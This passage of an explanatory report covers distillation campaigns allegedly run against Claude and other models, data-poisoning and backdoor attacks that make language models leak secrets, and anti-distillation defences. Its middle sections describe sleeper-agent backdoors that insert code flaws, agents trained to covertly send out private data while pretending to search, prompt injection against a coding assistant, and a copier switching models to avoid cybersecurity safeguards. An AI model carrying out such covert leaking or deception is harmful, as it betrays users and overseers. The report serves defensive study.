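where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token that the student already expected with a probability of 90% adds only 0.1 to the sum, while one to which it gave 1% adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where it differs most from the teacher. When researchers at Google introduced the method in 2015, the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities. Today's copiers can manage with text alone, so hiding log probabilities doesn't stop them.

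Some answers are much more useful than others for training a copy. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained student models on maths solutions from teacher models designed to resist copying. Students that gave more weight to the most useful solutions scored roughly 50% higher, in relative terms, than students that weighted all solutions equally.

A copier can also use the teacher as a grader. The student writes answers, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the student to produce answers that score highly. The student learns from its own attempts instead of imitating the teacher's text.

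The reasoning that a model writes before its answer is especially valuable for training a student. Allouah and colleagues use a problem about a driver who covers 37,000 miles every four months for nine years. The reasoning shows that a year contains three four-month periods, so the driver covers 111,000 miles a year, and multiplying by nine gives the answer, 999,000 miles. A student can reuse those steps on other problems, but cannot learn them from the answer alone. Long reasoning also shows how the teacher finds and corrects its mistakes.

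### Permitted and forbidden uses

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave two examples in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics often distil commercial models for research, which the field largely accepts as long as they aren't building a competitor. Some developers let even competitors distil their models. DeepSeek's terms for R1, for example, let anyone train other language models on its output, according to 林 (2026) in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*.

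OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. A customer who does so breaks a contract but does not necessarily commit theft. Toner thinks copying might count as taking a trade secret by improper means if it recreates a competitor's training data, but she treats this as an open legal question. Anthropic also alleges the use of stolen payment cards or false identities to open accounts, which would be fraud whatever the buyer did with the answers.

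The American companies are in a somewhat awkward position to accuse others of theft. Fortune (2026) asked what separates theft from standard industry practice, and Anthropic itself has paid to settle a copyright case over books it collected.

### What the US agencies and Anthropic allege

The broadest accusation came on 8 September 2026 from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. In their joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation campaigns (2026), the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They are claiming that officials probably knew about the copying, not that officials ordered or paid for it. The agencies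 also call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say that it considerably shortened their work and reduced their costs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies concentrated on programming, tool use and tasks with many steps. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

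Two days after the advisory, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven companies and gave much higher counts.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
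| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

The periods differ, so the columns don't show how fast any one campaign grew. Not every exchange is a training example. Zhipu used most of its traffic over one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help with its research and internal software.

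Anthropic says that Moonshot also forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to selected users of coding tools. Both companies also saved exchanges for training. The forwarded requests included working passwords and internal documents from customers who probably didn't know that an American company was receiving them.

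If this is true, someone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service may have been testing Claude. Tests of the published weights on the tester's own machines would be unaffected, because a local copy can't forward anything to Anthropic.

### The replies and the unpublished evidence

The companies have said very little. None of the three that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the report. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer questions about the advisory (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). According to 林, Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek did not reply to a request sent outside office hours.

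In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, as Chow reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes the exchange. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

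Xia's timeline makes it very unlikely that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers from the start, but it doesn't rule out a last round of training on them, since that stage is short. The timeline's starting date is also doubtful. Lawfare reported in October that the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and that they returned on 1 July. If Fable was one of them, Moonshot could have used it before the withdrawal.

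The advisory repeats the claim about Fable and K3, but Anthropic's September report gives it little support. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or its more powerful Mythos models, and the only attempt to distill Fable that it describes was Zhipu's. Moonshot's forwarded requests went mostly to Claude Opus.

The Chinese government rejects these accusations. In July, its Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that they lacked any evidence or legal basis, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. After the advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique used around the world and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run Global Times, Chen and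 Li (2026) add that the advisory gave no evidence.

That criticism is largely fair. The agencies don't explain how they concluded that the Chinese government was probably aware, or how they traced the copied answers into particular models. Their claim that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy rests on the scale of the campaigns, which shows how much the companies wanted the answers but not how much they gained from them. The agencies may have secret intelligence, but readers can't judge it.

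Public release dates also show a mistake in the advisory. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 existed. Later versions of V3 and R1 might explain some of the entries, but not GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that permits distillation.

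Anthropic gives a more specific account. It says it identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and that other firms had in some cases seen the same users. In February, it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. But it hasn't published the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Outsiders can reasonably accept that Claude received a great many suspicious requests but be less sure who sent each batch and what happened to the answers.

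A little evidence comes from outside the American companies and government. The Stack reports on a paper by eight researchers from seven institutions, which suggests that some open-weight models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, may have learned from the hidden reasoning of commercial models.

### How much of a system it rebuilds

Early research suggested that a copier would gain mostly style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of answers, mostly from ChatGPT. Human raters thought the results were about as good as ChatGPT. In tests of knowledge and ability, however, the trained models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover well. Their answers sounded confident and well organised but still contained factual errors.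 The researchers concluded that a better base model would help more than training on more copied answers.

DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models of January 2025 made distillation look much more powerful. According to *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026), DeepSeek had R1 produce around 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them for correctness and readability, and used them to fine-tune six open models from the Qwen and Llama families, without reinforcement learning on those six. For comparison, DeepSeek's paper on R1 also describes a Qwen model that the company trained by reinforcement learning instead of on R1's solutions.

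| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's solutions | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters, trained on R1's solutions | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters, trained on R1's solutions | 28.9% | 33.8% |

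On the maths test, the 7-billion-parameter student beat a model more than four times its size that had been trained without a teacher. On the science questions, where guessing scores 25%, the smallest student had learned very little. So the students gained real ability, but how much depended on the model DeepSeek started with. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' view of base models better than it fits their pessimism about imitation.

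The two results differ because DeepSeek used far more text, removed wrong solutions and included the full reasoning. It also concentrated on maths and programming, where software can check answers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) considers copying one ability a greater threat to commercial APIs than copying a model's general behaviour, because a copier can use all their queries on something valuable. The campaigns that Anthropic describes concentrated on a few abilities.

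DeepSeek could read all of R1's reasoning because R1 was its own model, whereas someone copying Claude normally sees only a summary. Allouah and colleagues trained student models on the summaries that commercial models show to customers, and the students still gained some ability, without any special effort to pick out the best examples. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

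The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are less than a fifth of DeepSeek's 800,000 solutions, so they could have improved particular skills but probably not a whole model. The 151 million that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba are nearly 190 times as many as those solutions, so Alibaba would have plenty of training material even if it threw most of the exchanges away.

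The answers themselves are cheap. If a provider charges $25 for a million tokens of output, 151 million exchanges with 2,000 tokens of output each would cost about $7.5 million, plus the charge for the text sent with each request. That $7.5 million is about a quarter of what Denain and Wu estimate for a year's final training runs at MiniMax or Z.ai. The copier saves much of the cost of expert answers and practice tasks, but still has to pay for the base model, the chips and the engineers.

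Toner reached a similar conclusion. She told the Senate that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models, but that a company can't steal a whole model this way. Distillation lets it speed up or skip some stages of its own development, mainly by supplying training data. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies follow American ones so closely, since they also have inventive researchers and other ways of obtaining secrets. Earlier that month, for instance, hackers had taken four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to American developers. Toner relied on public information and spoke five months before the advisory, but the advisory contains nothing that would overturn her judgement.

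Even the White House has described the copies as limited. In April, Kratsios wrote that they don't match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also doubted that their abilities would last as detection improved, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in September, saying that companies that distil American models "can never get ahead of us". That might be true of a company that only imitated, but one with its own chips and researchers can improve a distilled model by reinforcement learning, which doesn't require a better model to imitate.

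The small gap between open-weight and closed models doesn't show how much anyone copied. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI had estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Copying could produce a short lag, but so could good research or the use of others' published methods. The longer lag in cybersecurity might mean that safeguards stop closed models from giving copiers useful answers, or that Chinese developers have worked less on that skill. Measuring the effect of copying properly would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, and only the companies involved have the material to do that.

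A student model doesn't automatically inherit the teacher's safeguards, because the copiers choose which answers to train it on and can leave out refusals. Anthropic also reports that student models can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities from copied reasoning that contains little about either subject. It gives no measurements for this, but the claim is plausible because general reasoning helps with most tasks.

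### Detecting and limiting the campaigns

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The people running distillation campaigns get around this through resellers that operate large networks of accounts. When an account shows signs of resale or use from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, the company can demand proof of identity and ban users who don't provide it. It has also tightened checks on its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which fraudsters often used. These checks make each account more expensive to replace, but honest customers have to go through them too.

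Identity checks have no effect on transcripts that someone else has already collected. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from apps and services that passed users' requests on to Claude. It also accuses MiniMax of setting up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect such conversations. Many of the resellers' customers may be ordinary users, so checking their identities wouldn't reveal where the answers end up.

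The provider can also look for patterns in the requests. PRADA, an early system from 2019, raised an alarm when the mix of a customer's queries differed from normal use. Checking one customer at a time isn't enough for today's campaigns. Alibaba's traffic peaked at roughly 850 exchanges a day per account, which is easy to notice, but the requests that Moonshot forwarded averaged fewer than six a day per account, no more than an ordinary user might send. A prompt asking for careful data analysis is also harmless on its own, but not when hundreds of linked accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Anthropic therefore looks for accounts that share payment methods, timing or very similar prompts, and tries to identify the organisation behind them before it acts.

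A ban may stop the copying only briefly. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another group, part of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Stricter detection would catch more copying, but Toner warns that it would also flag legitimate customers. For example, a company testing its own product may send thousands of nearly identical requests.

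Providers can see more of a campaign if they share what they know, as both Toner and the agencies recommend. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu used another American developer's best model to solve cybersecurity exercises and Claude to grade the solutions, so each provider could see only part of the campaign. Zhipu had first tried Fable but gave up because of its cybersecurity safeguards and switched to models that its staff considered less protected. One company's defences can therefore push copiers towards its competitors. Toner prefers sharing to measures aimed only at distillation, because the same information helps companies catch other kinds of misuse.

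Hiding a model's reasoning makes each answer less useful for distillation, rather than limiting the number of answers. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic encrypts the full version. This also makes the model less useful to honest developers, who can't see exactly where its reasoning went wrong. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek both still recovered full reasoning it had meant to hide, and that it is strengthening its defences. In October, the security company Xint reported a flaw in how OpenAI's software shortens long conversations. The flaw let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, and Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, notes that it could have made distillation cheaper.

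The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make those answers less useful for training. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) says that defences against distillation are at an early stage and notes that many earlier protections for machine-learning models worked only until attackers adapted.

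## Poisoned training data that makes a system leak

An attacker who tampers with a model's training may be able to extract private training data and confidential files that the model handles in use, whereas distillation yields only the answers that the model would give any customer. The attacker can plant text in the training data or publish a doctored model for others to build on. Both methods have worked in experiments, mostly with small models.

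### Planted text that exposes a secret

In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) tested whether an attacker who adds a few examples to a training set can use them to learn about the rest. They trained small versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text, and hid in it a passage ending in a random six-digit number. The attacker knew the whole passage except the number.

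After training, the attacker looked up the probability that the model gave to each of the million possible numbers. Any language model gives 123456 a higher probability than 418463, so the attacker compared these probabilities with those from similar models that had not been trained on the secret. The attacker's list of guesses began with the numbers that stood out most in this comparison.

The attacker planted the same passage 64 times, each time followed by zeros, to move the real number up the list. This makes the model treat every other number as extremely unlikely, so the one training example with the real number has a larger effect. In the strongest version, the attacker also chose the passage that preceded the secret. In practice, an attacker might do this by sending the victim a message just before the victim types a password. Source code and random words worked better than ordinary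 prose.

Tramèr and colleagues used the same idea against two other kinds of model, an image classifier and a program that predicts people's incomes.

| What the attacker wanted to know | Planted examples | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a particular image was in the training data | 8 | 7% of such images found | 59% |
| Whether a person in the training data was a woman | 16 | 1% of women found | 30% |
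| The six-digit number | 64 | 9,018 guesses | 230 guesses |

In the first two rows, the attacker wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other cases. In the last row, the figures are medians.

The attack on the six-digit number depends on favourable conditions. Planting the 64 copies without choosing the passage reduced the guesswork only about 3.5-fold on average, compared with 16-fold when the attacker did both. The copies helped only if the attacker knew at least eight tokens of the text before the secret. The attacker also needs the model's probabilities, which most commercial APIs now hide. The method therefore suits short secrets in predictable places, such as a password in a standard configuration file, but not a training recipe, which is far too long to guess this way.

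### Base models that capture private data

Attackers can rarely add text to a company's fine-tuning data, because developers usually curate it in private, as *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. But many companies start from a free base model they download, and an attacker can tamper with that model instead.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, built base models that store some of the victim's fine-tuning examples in their own weights. They made use of the way training corrects a model. A single unit in a network multiplies its input x by a list of weights w, adds a constant b, and passes the result on if it is positive. When an example activates the unit, training changes both:

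change in w = −η × g × x

change in b = −η × g

Here η is the size of the training step, and g measures how the unit's output affected the error. Dividing the change in the weights by the change in the constant gives x, the private example. If x is (0.2, 0.9) and η × g is 0.5, the weights change by −0.10 and −0.45 and the constant by −0.5, so division recovers 0.2 and 0.9. The attacker can work out the changes because they chose the starting values.

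Normally, thousands of later examples would change the same weights and blur the record. Feng and Tramèr set each trap so that few examples would activate it and the first to do so would usually switch it off for the rest of training.

They tested the traps on BERT, an older text model, and on an image model called ViT. The traps in BERT captured nearly perfect copies of questions in the fine-tuning data, such as "how is easter sunday's date determined?", and those in ViT captured recognisable greyscale pictures. Each trap holds one example, and the researchers used fewer traps than the model had categories to choose from, so they recovered at most a few dozen examples. The traps also made the models less accurate, and the published results leave out runs in which fine-tuning failed altogether.

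The attacker had to read the victim's fine-tuned weights to get these results. Feng and Tramèr also recovered an image from a much simpler network with fewer than 10,000 queries, but they didn't do this with BERT or ViT.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* that an attacker can extract training prompts without access to the victim's weights. They trained open models to respond to a secret instruction by repeating prompts from the models' training data. After a victim fine-tunes such a model on new prompts, the same instruction makes it repeat those instead, so the attacker needs only ordinary customer access to the finished product.

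The researchers tried this on four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning each on sets of 5,000 examples. Without knowing how the prompts began, they recovered up to 76.3% of them word for word. If the attacker knew every opening word, the figure rose to 94.9%. Even without tampering, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters leaked 9.1% of its prompts in one test, compared with 39.6% for a doctored version.

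The attack takes a large but realistic number of queries. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 answers for each likely opening word, and 50 opening words covered most of the prompts. That makes 100,000 answers, fewer than the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026. The attacker also gets many invented prompts mixed in with the real ones.

Passwords and access keys are harder to extract this way because they are random and appear rarely. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) targeted them in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* by tampering with a model's software rather than its weights. They found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, came with their own code that the user has to run. In their experiment, the tampered code searched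 the victim's data for secrets during fine-tuning and made the model memorise them. The attacker later recovered over 98% of the secrets exactly by asking the model. Keeping the training computers offline doesn't prevent this, because the secrets leak later through the model's answers.

Two other papers extend traps to LoRA, which Feng and Tramèr had left for future work. LoRA is a popular form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of additional weights. *MineGrad* (2026) recovers data by tampering with both the base model and the LoRA parts, although its attacker reads the training updates directly. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) concerns organisations that train a model jointly without sharing their data. Its trap leaves the model's normal outputs mathematically unchanged, so testing the model before use would not reveal it.

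All these attacks endanger companies that build on other people's models more than they endanger OpenAI or Anthropic, which train their own. For leading developers, attacks through the training data matter more.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of an attack depends much more on the number of planted documents than on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest models' data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%,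 which for a large model would mean planting an enormous amount of text.

Each document planted to create the backdoor contained some normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The trained models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. An attacker could use this to disrupt a service, but the gibberish would not reveal any secrets.

A model has much more to learn if it is to steal secrets. It must recognise a secret, have access to it when the trigger appears, and put it where the attacker can collect it. Souly and colleagues say they don't know whether more complex behaviour needs more planted examples, and they didn't test whether their backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text gradually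 weakened the backdoor.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) comes closer to theft but used far more poisoned data. The researchers trained AI agents to send out private data when a trigger appeared, while pretending to look something up. For each subject area, they used 125,000 poisoned examples, 2,500 for each of 50 triggers. They didn't establish that the attack needs so many, so the minimum could be much lower. They also trained the agents themselves, whereas an outside attacker would have to get the examples into someone else's training data.

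Some training data is easier to poison than other data. Anyone can publish a web page that a developer might collect, but the page can't contain secrets its author doesn't know. It can only teach the model a habit, which becomes useful to the attacker if the developer later gives the model access to confidential files. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues think an attacker could infiltrate them. Hackers who break into a data supplier, as they did at Mercor in 2026, could do more lasting damage by altering files than by copying them.

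### Internal tools that pass on secrets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added data poisoning to RAND's list of ways to steal know-how. In this attack, poisoned training data makes an AI developer's internal model leak secrets when triggered. The attacker doesn't need to break into the company's code repository, because the company has already given the model access to it.

Their example is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, failed to remove this behaviour, which is good evidence that a backdoor can survive such training. The study is weaker evidence for the rest of RAND's scenario, because the researchers had full control of the training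 and the models didn't steal anything.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a backdoor that made a model reveal its operator's hidden instructions when the input reached a certain length. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. So later training reduces the risk, but a thief who can try repeatedly may need the backdoor to work only once.

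Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite no real case in which someone stole a developer's secrets through poisoned training data. They say real examples of attacks on AI systems are scarce because the field is new, and warn companies not to take much comfort from this. The attack is plausible because each step has worked in some published experiment, but none has shown the whole attack, in which poisoned web pages lead an assistant at a real company to leak the company's code.

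Coding assistants can also leak by accident, even without a backdoor. If an assistant can search a company's whole codebase, or was trained on it, its suggestions may contain code that the user isn't allowed to open. An engineer who asks for help with a slow training run might get a method that another team is keeping secret. An insider who noticed this could keep asking to get more.

Outsiders also have a quicker method than poisoning, called prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI assistant reads while it works. In 2025, researchers showed that it could be used to take source code and access keys from private repositories through GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used coding assistant. The attacker doesn't have to influence the training or wait for a new model. A thief who can get an assistant to read their text would probably choose prompt injection over poisoning,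 unless the company filters such instructions well.

### What the thief gains

None of these attacks yields a model's weights. A model can't reproduce its weights from its training data because they aren't in it. An agent with access to the weight files would still have to send terabytes out of the data centre, past any egress limit.

The thief gets material for training another model. The best result of Zhang and colleagues, in which the attacker knows every opening word, amounts to about 4,700 prompts, while DeepSeek used 800,000 worked solutions for its smaller reasoning models. But a thief can cheaply have a strong model answer the stolen prompts, and prompts from doctors or engineers may be hard to get any other way. Source code and design notes from an internal assistant are worth more to a rival with its own chips.

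An access key could be the most valuable thing to steal, because it is short enough to leak in a single answer and might open the storage where the company keeps everything else.

### Checking origins and limiting access

For base models, the simplest precaution is to check that the file is the one its maker released. A second paper called *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), by Wen and colleagues, recommends that developers publish checksums, short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters the file. A checksum exposes a doctored copy uploaded under a familiar name, but it can't help if the original maker planted the backdoor, so buyers also have to decide which makers they trust. They should review any code that comes with a model, or choose a model that runs on standard software.

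Testing the model is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues asked a doctored model to repeat its training prompts, using different words from the secret instruction. The test recovered 26.7% of them, far more than from a normal model and enough that it might have alerted a careful buyer. When they used a meaningless phrase as the secret instruction instead, the same test recovered only 6.2%, close to the 4.6% from a normal model. Ordinary performance tests are no better, since the fine-tuned model in *MetaBackdoor* sorted news articles correctly 91.55% of the time, against 91.68% for a clean one.

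A developer can record who supplied each training file and when it changed, and can limit who can edit it. This works for commissioned data, where a company knows its suppliers, but not for the whole web. A filter that has to catch 250 documents among billions will probably miss some. Developers should therefore assume that any model trained on web text might contain a backdoor, and restrict what it can access.

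An internal assistant should be able to open only the files that its user may open. The company can enforce this when the assistant looks files up, but not once a model has trained on them, because their contents are then mixed into its weights. Restricted code is therefore safer in a searchable store than in the training data of a shared assistant, although the assistant will be less helpful with problems that involve several teams' code. Limiting the outside addresses that an agent can contact also makes it harder for a backdoor or a prompt injection to leak data.

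The most dependable defence is to keep secrets out of the training data, since a model can't memorise what it has never seen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for a review before anyone trains a model on confidential design notes, and for giving such a model the same protections as the notes. Automatic filters can remove passwords and keys, but they miss some. Li and colleagues cite an investigation by Canadian regulators, who found sensitive information in conversations used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite filtering and human review. A company should also replace its access keys regularly, so that any key a model has memorised soon stops working.

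When private data is the reason for fine-tuning, the company can't leave it out, but it can still set its software to train the model only on the answers, not the prompts. Several popular tools train on both by default, and the attack by Zhang and colleagues relies on this. Training only on the answers should make their attack much less effective, though it wouldn't protect secrets in the answers.

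Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee by limiting how much any one example can change the model and adding random noise to the training. The guarantee holds even if an attacker has poisoned the data, but strict settings make the model noticeably worse. Many companies choose looser settings because they believe real attacks fall well short of the theoretical worst case. Feng and Tramèr showed that a doctored base model can bring an attack close to that worst case, so loose settings are unsafe if the company doesn't trust the model's maker. Differential privacy also protects individual records, such as a password in one file, better than it protects know-how. A training method that engineers discuss in hundreds of documents can still shape what the model learns.

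## Poisoned answers and decoys that spoil a thief's copy

Developers can defend against copying by poisoning the material that a copier will train on. The source code of Claude Code, which Anthropic released by accident in March 2026, contained one such defence. Researchers have built others that alter a model's answers or plant false entries in a database. Most have done well in their designers' tests, but real copiers can respond in more ways than the copiers in those tests.

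### Fake tools in Claude Code

Claude Code gives the model a list of tools, such as one for reading files and one for running commands. The model uses a tool by writing its name and the necessary details. alex000kim found a switch in the leaked code that makes the program ask Anthropic's server to add fake tools to the list. If a rival recorded the traffic and trained a model on it, that model might call tools that don't exist, which would waste steps and could make it fail at tasks.

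The code is good evidence that Anthropic built this request and meant it to hinder distillation, because the switch has "anti-distillation" in its name. The request went out only from the command-line version of Claude Code, and only if Anthropic had turned the feature on. Anything beyond this is inference, because the server adds the fake tools after the request has left the customer's computer. The leaked program doesn't show how many customers received them or whether any rival trained on them. A recording made on the customer's computer might contain the tools only if Claude mentioned or called one in its answer.

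A second mechanism replaced the text that Claude writes between tool calls with a summary, but only for Anthropic's own staff. alex000kim thought that a serious copier could work out how to avoid both mechanisms after about an hour with the source code, and that Anthropic's real protection was probably legal.

### Misleading probabilities

Research on poisoned answers began with image classifiers, which return a probability for each category. A copier trains a new classifier to give the same probabilities, and each example pushes the copy's weights in a particular direction. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) altered the probabilities so that each example pushed the weights in a direction as far as possible from the right one.

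The owner doesn't know what the copier's model looks like, so the method calculates the directions on a stand-in with random weights. For each image, it finds the category that would mislead the stand-in most if it had all the probability, and mixes that answer with the true one:

altered answer = (1 − α) × true answer + α × misleading answer

Suppose the true answer is 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% fox, and the most misleading answer is 100% fox. If α is 0.2, the customer sees 56% cat, 16% dog and 28% fox. Cat still comes first, so a customer who wants only the most likely category gets the same answer.

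Orekondy and colleagues let copiers send 50,000 queries to each of six classifiers. On handwritten digits, the defence cut the strongest copier's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8% and the owner's by less than one percentage point. On 200 bird species, the copier's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the owner's by about two points. In one comparison, random noise reduced the owner's accuracy far more than the defence did for the same harm to the copier.

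A copier can respond by ignoring the probabilities and training only on the top category. When the defence never changed the top category, this in some cases restored all of the copy's lost accuracy. When the defence could change it, the copy in one test remained nine points less accurate. The defence therefore kept working only by sometimes giving customers the wrong category.

Later work improved both attacks and defences. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) presented a way to copy a classifier from its top categories alone, while *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) presented a defence that distorted the copier's training more than the 2019 method did. But chatbots mostly return text without probabilities, so a defence for them has to change the words.

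### Wording that makes a bad teacher

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how a model chooses each token. Normally the choice depends only on the model's probabilities. Their method adds a bonus for tokens that would harm a student trained on them, so each possible token gets the score

log p / τ + λ × harm

Here p is the teacher's probability for the token, the temperature τ controls how random the choice is, and λ sets the strength of the defence. "Harm" is how much a small training step on that token would increase a student's error on a chosen task, such as maths. If τ is 1 and the teacher gives two words probabilities of 60% and 40%, a bonus of 1 for the second word raises its chance to 64%.

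The method needs a stand-in for the unknown student, and retraining it for every possible token would take far too long. Savani and colleagues instead copy the stand-in and shift the copy's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the task. If the worse copy assigns a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would tend to make a student worse at the task too. Each token then takes one extra calculation with each of the two models.

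The test used a teacher with 7 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter student from a different model family than the stand-in. At a setting that left the teacher with 70% accuracy in maths, training on its answers made the student worse. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

The accuracy figures hide some of the cost to users. In these examples from the paper, the teacher's final answer was correct every time.

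| Teacher's overall accuracy | Problem | What a user would read |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | Saving for a wallet | Clear reasoning, with a stray "beverage" in the answer |
| 71% | A painter's sales | Unrelated words such as "fiber" and "drinks", a statement that the model isn't designed for sales calculations, then a clear solution |
| 28% | Beetles eaten in a forest | Long stretches of nonsense in English and Chinese |

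*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests should therefore also measure how fluent and usable the reasoning is. Newer methods try to keep it readable. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of the reasoning, so it stays coherent and copiers are less likely to notice. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the reasoning instead of steering each token. This reduced a student's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, to about 10%, close to guessing. Replacing only 30 tokens in an answer had little effect, which suggests very small changes may not be enough.

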